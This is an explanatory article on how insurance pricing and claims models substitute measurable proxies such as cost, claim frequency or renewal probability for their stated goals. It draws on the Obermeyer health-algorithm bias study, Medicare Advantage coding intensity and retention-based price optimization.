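# Proxy objectives and hidden optimization targets in automated insurance underwriting

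## How does an insurance model turn a goal into a number to optimize?

Insurance underwriting means deciding whom to insure and on what terms. An insurer collects many small premiums and pays a few large claims, so it has to estimate what each customer will cost. Insurers now give much of this work to statistical and machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past policies and apply them to new ones. They also use models after the sale to sort claims and flag those a person should examine.

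Each of these systems has an intended goal, which is what it is publicly or legally supposed to achieve, such as setting prices that follow risk or paying for necessary care. A model can't be fitted to a goal stated only in words, so someone has to choose a quantity that the company records, such as dollars paid in claims, and fit the model to that. This quantity is called the training target, or label. The objective can change when the label is chosen, and it can change again between the label and the decision a customer receives.

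### From a driver to a premium

To price car insurance for a 17-year-old man, an insurer starts with claim frequency, the number of claims it expects from him in a year. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025), a manual for the actuaries who price insurance, simulates a car portfolio with a starting frequency of 5%. In this simulation, a 17-year-old man has 4.65 times that frequency and a woman of the same age has 2.55 times. His expected frequency is 0.05 × 4.65 = 0.2325, a little under one claim every four years.

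Multipliers like these usually come out of a generalized linear model, or GLM. In the form that Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, recommend for building price lists, the logarithm of the predicted outcome μ is a sum:

ln μ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are rating factors, the variables used to set a premium, such as age or vehicle type. Software chooses the b's that best fit past data. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product, which is why a car premium is typically a base figure multiplied by several factors.

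Next comes severity, the average cost of a claim. In an example from Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, 7,500 claims produce $18.75 million of losses, or $2,500 each. Multiplying the young man's frequency by that severity gives 0.2325 × $2,500 = $581.25. This is his loss cost, the expected claims cost of the policy before expenses and profit. (A real insurer would model severity by driver as well.)

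The premium has to cover more than claims. Seminar slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), the professional body for property and casualty actuaries, give the standard equation, in which premium equals the sum of losses, claim-handling expenses, underwriting expenses and underwriting profit. If the last three come to $58.75, $80 and $80, the driver's premium is $800.

Up to this point, every dollar traces back to a cost or a stated margin, but the price on the renewal letter may not. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) separates the technical premium, the insurer's most accurate internal estimate of expected claims, from the commercial premium, which is what the insurer charges for the cover. The paper's example is a customer's sex, which generally affects the technical premium but which European Union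 law keeps out of the commercial one. Any gap between the two premiums moves money from one kind of customer to another.

A retention model, which estimates the probability that a customer renews at a given price, can create a different kind of gap. Suppose the model estimates that the driver has a 90% chance of renewing at $800 and an 85% chance at $880. Claims and expenses are $720 at either price. The insurer therefore expects a profit of 0.90 × $80 = $72 at the lower price and 0.85 × $160 = $136 at the higher one, even though the driver's risk is the same. Changing premiums according to how customers respond to price is called price optimization. Denuit and colleagues assume insurers don't do this, because they study prices that vary only with risk.

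*Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) defines the best pricing rule as the one with the highest expected reward. A pricing rule assigns a price to each customer, and each price brings a reward, which may be profit or revenue. If the reward is revenue, the objective does not include expected claims.

The insurer also applies an underwriting rule, a yes-or-no test on the application, often before it quotes a price. A simple rule would decline anyone whose expected frequency is above 0.25. It would accept the driver here, whose expected frequency is 0.2325.

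### After a claim arrives

Claims models mostly sort, flag and time payments. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, has surveyed insurers about them. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 44 home insurers were using models for triage (sorting incoming claims) and 44 for subrogation (recovering money from whoever caused the loss). Only two used them to determine the settlement amount. By contrast, 50 car insurers used models for that purpose.

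Insurers mainly use fraud models to pick out claims for further investigation. Some also use them to fast-track claims with a low fraud risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026). So two people with equally valid claims may wait very different lengths of time, even if no model rejects claims.

Health insurers also handle prior authorization, the approval of a treatment or stay before they agree to pay. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that, among companies selling individual major medical plans, 68% were using or exploring models to approve such requests and 12% to deny them. The lower figure for denials is somewhat reassuring, but a model that approves the easy requests at once also selects which requests must wait for a reviewer.

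### Five links where the objective can change

A goal passes through a stated purpose, a business objective, a training target, a decision rule and staff's use of the output before it affects the customer. The objective can change at any of these stages.

A stated goal may be too vague to determine which number to optimize. An insurer that promises "fair" prices could mean that average premiums are equal across groups, or that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims whatever their group. Denuit and colleagues point out that no premium can meet the strict statistical forms of both standards unless group membership has no bearing on claims. Someone has to choose between them, and customers can't tell from the word "fair" which one was chosen.

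The business objective brings in what the company wants for itself. *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (Kshirsagar, Hsu et al., 2020) describes a model of medical cost built with a large US insurer that covers employers' staff. A main test was whether the model could find employers whose staff would cost less than 95% of the insurer's own forecast, because the insurer could offer those employers a lower renewal price and keep their business. The model found 84% of them. It was trained to predict cost, but the purpose of the search was to help the insurer keep customers. That shift in purpose is benign for the employers who get a discount, but it still departs from simply charging each group what it is likely to cost.

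Problems with the training target usually arise because the recorded quantity only approximates the one people have in mind. Chalk and colleagues build a model of aircraft accidents with a label named "number of claims", which actually records whether a registered aircraft matches an entry in a federal accident database. Only about half of the accident records found a match, and many of the rest involved foreign aircraft. The manual also warns that an aircraft can be a total loss without anyone reporting it to that database. Chalk and colleagues disclose these limits and use the data only for teaching, but a label with the same name in a company's pricing system might carry no such warning.

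The decision rule turns a prediction into an action. If the insurer in the car example lowers its underwriting cutoff from 0.25 to 0.20 without changing any prediction, it refuses the 17-year-old, although charging him $800 would have covered his expected cost and left a profit. If the company's stated purpose is to offer everyone a price that matches their risk, the cutoff replaces that purpose with avoiding people who claim often.

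Staff can also change the objective without changing the software. In Gaffney's comparison of car insurers, the most common claims use was giving adjusters background information, at 96 companies. If that information included a predicted settlement, and supervisors asked for a written explanation whenever an adjuster paid more than predicted, the estimate would become a ceiling on payments.

### Proxies, hidden targets and Goodhart's law

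A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of its intended goal. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are harmless and public. For example, insurers use loss cost as a proxy for risk and explain it in their filings to regulators. A hidden optimization target is a quantity that shapes a system's decisions without the knowledge of customers, regulators or others who rely on the system's stated purpose. One example would be a customer's probability of renewing, if an insurer used it to raise a premium that it described as risk-based. The term does not imply intent, since a company may leave a target undisclosed merely because no one asked about it.

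Insurers disclose little about the data and models they use. Fewer than 10% of the home insurers in Gaffney's survey told customers more than the law requires about what data they used and why. Cole and colleagues report that around 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers use outside data or models under contracts that limit what regulators can see.

Proxy discrimination, in which permitted variables stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, is a different problem from a proxy objective. A model can have the right objective and still discriminate in this way.

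Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. For example, the time an insurer takes to close a claim may be a decent sign of good service. If the insurer pays adjusters based on that time, some will close claims too early, and customers will have to reopen them. The average closing time will fall while service gets worse.

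Software can produce a similar effect even when nobody is gaming the system. In a common method of price optimization, the insurer estimates demand from past sales and then picks the price with the highest estimated revenue. Günther and colleagues note that bias in the demand estimate carries through to the chosen prices and can inflate the revenue forecast. When the insurer compares many prices, the model is more likely to have overestimated revenue for the one that looks best than for the others. The estimate can therefore be reasonable on average but unreliable at the price the insurer selects.

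### Target error and prediction error

A model can fail because it predicts its label badly or because it was given the wrong label to predict, and the two problems have different remedies. An insurer, for instance, might want to charge two drivers according to each one's expected cost.

| Driver | Claims per year | Average claim | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | $1,000 | $200 |
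| B | 0.05 | $6,000 | $300 |

Suppose the insurer fits a model to claim frequency alone and ranks customers by the result. Even though the model predicts both drivers' frequencies exactly, it ranks A as the worse risk because A claims more often, although A costs less to insure. More data would not correct this mistake, called target error, and would make the insurer more confident in the wrong ranking.

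Now suppose the insurer fits the model to yearly cost but has few records, and the model estimates $260 for A and $240 for B. The order is wrong again, this time because of prediction error. The label is right, and more data or a better method should bring the estimates toward $200 and $300.

The usual tests of a model catch only the second kind. Chalk and colleagues score their model with a pseudo-R², which is zero for a model that predicts the same average for everyone and 100% for one that predicts every record perfectly. They calculate it on data not used to fit the model, which is a sensible guard against overfitting. But the pseudo-R² compares predictions with the label, so a frequency model could score higher than every alternative and still rank A above B.

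Frequency may be the right target for someone deciding where to spend money on preventing crashes, and Chalk and colleagues suggest such a use for a model of road accidents by British region. Whether a target is wrong depends on the goal, which is not in the data. In the best-known case from health care, an algorithm was meant to find medical need but predicted patients' costs instead.

### How widely insurers use these models, and what records they leave

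The NAIC has published four surveys of larger insurers. Its *Artificial Intelligence* overview gives the totals, which count companies that use, plan to use or are exploring artificial intelligence or machine learning.

| Line of business | Report issued | Insurers responding | Use, plan or explore | GLMs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
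| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The rows are not comparable because of the difference in the last column. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) explains that the car and home surveys left out generalized linear models (GLMs), the standard pricing models, while the life and health surveys included them. The first two rows therefore understate how many insurers rely on predictive models of some kind. They are also old, since the car insurers answered in 2021. The "exploring" category is broad too, although in health the NAIC found that 84% of companies were already applying the techniques.

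In 2023, 54% of home insurers used the more advanced models in claims and 35% used them in rating, where retention modeling was one of the main applications. Gaffney suggests that state regulators' demand for transparency may have limited the use of such models in rating. About half of the underwriting models ran automatically, and the rest supported or supplemented a person's decision.

Insurance is worth studying in large part because of that regulatory demand. Most companies that deploy AI don't have to tell anyone what it optimizes. US insurers submit rates, rules and policy forms to state regulators, generally through a shared electronic system that NAIC's *Model Review Manual* (2025) describes, and in many states the public can read much of what they file. However, the NAIC restricts access to its own reviews of models, and a rate filing covers prices, so a fraud score or a triage model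 may never appear in one.

For claims, the evidence comes from appeals and lawsuits. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay can appeal, which produces a second decision on the same case that an outsider can compare with the first. But people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone an insurer turned down, so a high rate of reversals among them does not give the error rate for the rest. Lawsuits can force insurers to make internal documents public. Cole and colleagues cite one lawsuit alleging that algorithmic tools led to racial disparities in how State Farm processed claims, and another alleging that Cigna had a practice of rejecting claims by algorithm without a physician's review.

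## What happens when predicted cost stands in for medical need?

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programs for patients with complicated illnesses. These programs provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so health systems use software to pick out the patients who need them most. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that one widely used product ranked patients by how much they were likely to cost. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

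This algorithm allocated places in a care program and did not set premiums or decide whom to insure. It still matters for underwriting because insurers, as well as hospitals, used such scores, and because it was trained to predict next year's medical spending, which a health insurer would also predict to set a premium.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had the commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, which outside researchers rarely see. They also had patients' later health records. Working with a large academic hospital, they studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare.

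Each year the software calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts tend to miss illness in patients with poor access to care, who have fewer chances to be diagnosed, and this would make the gap look smaller than it was. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had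 more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier research suggests that the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in mortality.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected places in the program. They compared the White patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software made predictions for, which no model can know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better model might not reach it.

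### Why the model looked unbiased

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Obermeyer and colleagues applied this test to cost, and the algorithm came close to passing. Black patients at the median score later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, while in the top 5% of scores the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with actual costs would have found little to object to.

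The same test fails on health because spending relates to illness differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Even among those with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases, but do not estimate how much each one contributes. Whatever the causes, a model that forecasts spending accurately will also reproduce the shortfall in care.

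This is target error, so more claims data would not have helped. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a label as biased if groups with the same score still have different true outcomes, even when the score is the best possible forecast of the label and takes group membership into account. Fitting a separate model for each group, a common repair, can therefore backfire: it usually predicts the label better for everyone, but if the label is biased, it may make predictions less fair on the outcome that matters.

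Their analysis also shows why the laboratory results are useful evidence. If blood pressure reflects health in the same way for both groups, a gap in blood pressure between the groups at equal scores implies a gap in health. Finding no gap in blood pressure is weaker evidence that the groups are equally healthy, because a noisy measure can miss a real gap. An auditor with one good second measure can therefore establish that a problem exists more easily than rule one out.

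### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data, using the same method and changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

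| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label without doing badly on the others. A developer who looked only at the middle columns could have justified choosing any of the three. The share of Black patients, in the last column, varies much more, nearly doubling between the top row and the bottom. Obermeyer and colleagues call this label choice bias because it comes from the choice of what to predict.

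The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the existing inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

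That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, since almost nothing else changed. But it comes from a test on stored data, and the 2019 paper describes adding the improvements to the product as a goal for a future round of development. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* says the published results did not name the algorithm or its developer. Eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment to the magazine. A patient therefore had no easy way to learn whether an insurer used the product, or which label the product used.

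Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%. The simulation left out eligibility rules that the doctors had to follow, so the comparison isn't a clean test of their judgment. But it gives little support to the idea that a human reviewer will make up for a badly chosen label.

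A health label has limits too, because the sickest patients may not be the ones who benefit most from the program. Health systems want to enroll those who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the sickest. Someone with five stable, well-treated conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with two uncontrolled ones. To predict benefit, a developer would need to know how each patient would fare with the program and without it, and claims data record only one of those outcomes.

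Later work supports the main finding. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the choice of label with a measure of how a model learns from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the measure showed a clear difference between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but no statistically detectable difference when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, a difference remained with either label. Mhasawade and colleagues ran these experiments on synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Such work clarifies the mechanism, but it can't show whether vendors have changed the labels in their current products. Vendors had reason to keep using cost, since it was the industry's standard. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms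 by how well they predicted cost.

### Is cost the right target for pricing?

An insurer could argue that predicting cost is fine and that the mistake was using the prediction to allocate care. Powers, who co-wrote the study, also tied the harm to this use. He said that an algorithm that predicts cost will disadvantage Black patients if it is used to allocate resources by need, HMP Global Learning Network reported.

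The reply is largely right about premiums, because an insurer has to collect enough money to pay its claims. In the hospital's data, Black patients in the top 5% of scores cost about 4% more than White patients in the same band, so a premium based on the score would have slightly undercharged Black patients. A premium based on the number of chronic conditions, the label that reduced the disparity in the care program, would have created a worse disparity in price. It would have charged equally ill Black and White patients the same amount even though the Black patients cost $1,801 less, so Black patients would have paid for care they weren't getting.

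Avoidable cost is a better label than total cost for care management, even if the only aim is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice of total cost was reasonable on its face, since the program was partly meant to reduce costs. But such programs save money by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and home help. A buyer who cared only about savings would therefore want to predict avoidable costs. Patients identified by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on avoidable costs.

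The researchers' earlier conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), placed more of the blame on incentives. It describes cost as the right thing to optimize from the private perspective of hospitals and insurers, and attributes the problem to the difference between their aims and society's. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A better label helps both buyers and patients if developers chose total cost because it was convenient, but buyers who really want to minimize spending may have no use for a label that finds more illness. The manufacturer's cooperation is consistent with the convenience explanation, but one company's response to an embarrassing result is weak evidence about an industry.

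Pricing and allocation can also be hard to separate. A tool such as nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will use, and an insurer can use that forecast to plan its budget or to decide when to stop paying. The model's documentation may look the same in either case.

### When extra data makes the prediction worse

A developer who has only cost data can make predictions of medical need worse by adding more information about each patient to compensate for the poor label, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. The "kitchen sink" approach gives the model every available feature, on the assumption that useful ones will improve it and useless ones will do no harm. This assumption holds if the label is the true outcome or differs from it only by random noise, but it can fail if the label is biased.

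Suppose a health system wants to predict how much care its patients will need next year. Half its patients live near a hospital and get all the care they need. The rest live far away and get half the care they need. Both groups have the same recorded diagnoses, but the distant patients are a little sicker than their records suggest, because they see doctors less often and some of their illnesses have gone undiagnosed.

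| Patient | Care needed | Spending | Forecast from diagnoses alone | Forecast with distance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Far | $12,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

A model trained to predict spending from diagnoses alone can't distinguish the two, so it predicts the average of $8,000 for both. Once the developer adds distance, the model predicts everyone's spending exactly. But if the program has only one place, the more accurate model always assigns it to the patient who lives nearby and needs less care. The diagnosis-only model ranks them equally, so a coin toss would give the distant patient an even chance.

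Squared error tells the same story. Counting in thousands of dollars, the cruder model misses the true need by 2 and 4, so its average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The model with distance misses by 0 and 6, for an average of 18. The theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove accounts for the difference. Among people who are alike on the other features,

change in error on the true outcome = gain in accuracy on the label − 2 × Cov(new forecast, true outcome).

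Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. In the example, adding distance cuts the squared error on spending from 4 to 0, a gain of 4. The covariance between the new forecast and true need is −2, since the forecast is higher for the patient who needs less. The error on need therefore changes by 4 − 2 × (−2) = 8, rising from 10 to 18. Because the formula adds the gain on the label to the error on the true outcome, improving the label forecast increases that error unless the covariance is at least half the gain.

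In a model of this simple form, the rule for a single feature is to leave it out if its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs when the other features are held fixed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with policing. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. Including district in the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of crime less accurate.

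The researchers also tested the idea on the synthetic records from the care-management study. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would have enrolled. The smaller model would have enrolled more of these patients at every program size they tried, and more Black patients too. It had an advantage on this measure because current diagnoses are a good guide to next year's diagnoses. Even so, a health system with only cost labels could have improved its selection by removing the other 22 predictors.

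Developers will often find the rule hard to apply. They can calculate a feature's correlation with the label, but not with the true outcome, which they haven't recorded. They have to rely on knowledge of how the data arose, or measure the true outcome for a smaller sample. The larger model will always score higher on a standard accuracy test.

### How a diagnosis code becomes revenue

Patients in the care-management program didn't know that a formula was scoring them, so they couldn't respond to it, but insurers know the formula that sets their payments. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays them a fixed yearly amount for each member. If that amount were the same for everyone, a plan could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. To prevent this, CMS pays more for members it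 predicts will cost more, a practice called risk adjustment.

CMS fits its formula to spending in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Cost is a sensible label here because the purpose is to cover costs. The formula's weak point is its reliance on diagnosis codes that the plans submit.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, uses the example of a hypothetical member, Mr. Smith, who is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for a member with an average risk score of 1. The formula assigns points for his age, sex and conditions, which KFF totals at 1.034. CMS divides this by 1.067 to keep the average score at 1, then subtracts 5.9% to allow for the way private plans record diagnoses.

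Now the plan searches Mr. Smith's medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. That code adds 0.186 points.

| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Score after both adjustments | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

The plan receives $1,968 more, an increase of 18%, although Mr. Smith's health has not changed. (The points KFF lists for him add up to 1.010, not 1.034, but the dollar increase depends only on the extra 0.186.) The new code may well be accurate, but it still leads to overpayment on average because the formula's value for each code is based on data from traditional Medicare, where doctors need to record only the diagnoses that support the services they provide. Someone whose obesity turns up in a search of old records is likely to be cheaper to treat than someone whose doctor was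 already treating it.

Plans find codes through these searches, called chart reviews, and through health questionnaires. They sometimes use AI for the reviews and often reward members for completing the questionnaires. KFF found that chart reviews increased the payment for one in six members. Some of the added codes are wrong. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports on federal audits of one plan from each company. The auditors found that both plans had frequently exaggerated members' health needs, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the Justice Department alleged that a home health company had overcharged Medicare through its contracts with Cigna and Humana. The case ended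 in a settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

### How large is the overpayment?

The most widely cited estimates come from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that the government will spend 14% more, or $76 billion, on plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

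Coding accounts for $22 billion of this, according to MedPAC's own report, although KFF's brief gives the figure as $28 billion. MedPAC projects that members' risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and about 4% higher after the 5.9% reduction. The reduction is the same for every plan, so it is too large for some and far too small for others. In 2024, 16% of members belonged to plans that coded less heavily than the reduction accounts for, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

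A larger part, $57 billion, comes from what MedPAC calls favorable selection. (The parts add up to more than the total because, before counting either effect, MedPAC puts plan spending about $3 billion below traditional Medicare's.) People whose scores overpredict their spending are more likely to join private plans, partly, MedPAC says, because some people use less care than others for reasons unrelated to their health. The same gap between illness and spending kept Black patients out of the care-management program, where low spending made sick people look healthy. In Medicare Advantage, a plan is paid for a member's diagnoses and keeps the difference if the member rarely sees a doctor.

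Insurers dispute these numbers. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for the private plans, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS staff that puts the effect of coding at 1.5% to 2%, compared with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10%. Buck also cites a report that a change in MedPAC's method nearly quadrupled its estimate of overpayments for 2024, with no change in the program. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, argued that CMS in effect rebutted MedPAC by leaving the coding reduction at 5.9%, the legal minimum. That is weak evidence, because CMS has never gone above the minimum.

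The analysis by CMS staff deserves more weight, but it conflicts with MedPAC less than the memo implies. According to KFF, the staff estimated what coding would have added in 2022 if a newer version of the formula, designed to blunt the effect of coding, had already been in force. MedPAC's 10% was for the old formula. Its estimate for 2026, under the new formula, is 4%, and heavier coding in the intervening years could explain why that is still above the staff's 2%. Even if 2% were the right figure for 2026, the overall overpayment would fall only from 14% to about 12%, because most of it comes from selection.

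Critics are right that MedPAC's estimates change when its methods do, which is a good reason not to treat $76 billion as precise. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) counters that MedPAC describes its method in full and submits it to peer review every year. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, observe that few people contest the direction of the finding. The $76 billion is also not an estimate of profit. MedPAC says the extra money is the main reason plans can offer generous dental, vision and other benefits, and it estimates that plans provide standard Medicare benefits for 5% less than traditional Medicare would. It objects that taxpayers and people outside the plans help pay for the extras.

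The new version of the formula helped bring MedPAC's estimate of the overpayment down from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2026. From 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the plan can't link to a visit with a health care provider. CMS expects this to cut payments by 1.5%. KFF found that only a third of the diagnoses added by chart reviews in 2022 were unlinked, and it warns that insurers may put more effort into linking the rest.

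### Building fairness into the formula

Risk adjustment can also pay too little. If the formula underpredicts spending for people with mental illness, for example, a plan loses money on them and has a reason to make itself unattractive to them, perhaps by contracting with few psychiatrists. To address this problem, Anna Zink and Sherri Rose kept cost as the label in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2020) but changed what the software minimizes.

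An ordinary regression chooses the formula that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. A group's average shortfall matters only through its effect on that total, so a small group can be badly underpaid without much harm to the score. Zink and Rose added fairness terms. In a simplified form, the software minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ × (average underpayment for the group).

The number λ sets how much overall accuracy to sacrifice to reduce the group's shortfall. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary formula. Zink and Rose also tried strict constraints in place of a penalty. On a large set of commercial insurance claims, they reported that group fairness improved by as much as 98% while overall fit fell by about 4%.

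That trade-off is worthwhile if the aim is to stop plans from avoiding a group, and the method makes it explicit, since someone has to name the group and choose λ. But a plan that receives more for members with a mental illness has more reason to find and record mental illness, and the formula doesn't require it to spend the money on their treatment. The method also measures underpayment against past spending, so if a group has always received too little care, its costs will be low and the formula will appear to pay enough for it.

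## How can a premium depend on whether a customer will leave?

An insurer that predicts every customer's cost perfectly still has to choose what to charge. If it also has a retention model, it can charge more to people who are unlikely to leave, even when they cost no more to insure. Much of the public evidence of US insurers doing this concerns Allstate, partly because Maryland regulators asked it for details that insurers usually keep confidential.

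### The most profitable price

Let p be the price of a policy, c its cost (claims and expenses together) and r(p) the probability that the customer renews at that price. The insurer earns p − c if the customer stays and nothing if the customer leaves, so its expected profit is

(p − c) · r(p).

Adding a dollar to the price has two effects. The insurer collects the dollar if the customer stays, which is worth r(p) on average. But the customer also becomes slightly more likely to leave, and the insurer would then lose its whole margin. If |r′(p)| is the fall in the renewal probability per extra dollar, this second effect costs (p − c) · |r′(p)|. Profit peaks where the two are equal, which gives

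p = c + r(p) / |r′(p)|.

Only c depends on risk. The rest is a markup, which is larger for customers with a low price elasticity of demand, meaning those who tend to stay when the price rises.

Suppose two customers each cost $800 to insure and are certain to renew at a premium of $800. As the premium rises, the loyal customer's renewal probability falls in a straight line to zero at $1,800, or by 0.001 per dollar. The shopper's falls to zero at $1,300, or by 0.002 per dollar. For the loyal customer, r(p)/|r′(p)| is 1,800 − p, so the premium that maximizes expected profit satisfies p = 800 + (1,800 − p), which gives $1,300. For the shopper, p = 800 + (1,300 − p), which gives $1,050.

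| | Loyal customer | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $800 | $800 |
| Most profitable price | $1,300 | $1,050 |
| Chance of renewing at that price | 50% | 50% |
| Expected profit | $250 | $125 |

The loyal customer pays $250 more for the same risk. Few insurers would accept a 50% chance of losing each customer, and the formula leaves out the profit a customer may bring in later years. If that future profit is worth $200 per customer, the best prices drop to $1,200 and $950, still $250 apart. Insurers can also apply the same reasoning over time by attracting new customers with a low price and raising it at each renewal. UK regulators now restrict this practice for home and car insurance.

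The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) distinguishes individual price optimization, which sets each customer's price from cost and demand, from ratebook optimization, which adjusts the rating factors in an insurer's published plan. Under the ratebook method, everyone with the same risk profile pays the same premium. But a group can still pay more than it costs to insure if the insurer sets that group's factor high because its members rarely shop around.

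In 2013, Earnix, which sells optimization software, found that 45% of the large insurers it surveyed were using some form of the technique. Yet state regulators told the NAIC that few of the filings they received mentioned it.

### Keeping the most customers has a similar effect

Allstate has described setting prices to keep as many vehicles insured as possible, an objective that sounds more benign than profit. Its method, called Complementary Group Rating, starts from each policy's current premium and its indicated premium, which is calculated with a newer cost model. In a letter to Colorado's regulator, Allstate (2016) explained that each new price had to lie between these two premiums and within set limits on the change, which in Colorado were 20% up or down. Total premium across all customers had to stay the same. Among the sets of prices that met these conditions, Allstate picked the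 one its retention models predicted would keep the most vehicles insured.

Profit doesn't appear in this objective, but customers who are less sensitive to price can still pay more. Suppose the loyal customer and the shopper both pay $850 now, the new model indicates $950 for each, and the insurer needs $1,800 from the pair.

| | Loyal customer pays | Shopper pays | Expected renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
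| Equal increases | $900 | $900 | 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 |
| Retention maximized | $950 | $850 | 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75 |

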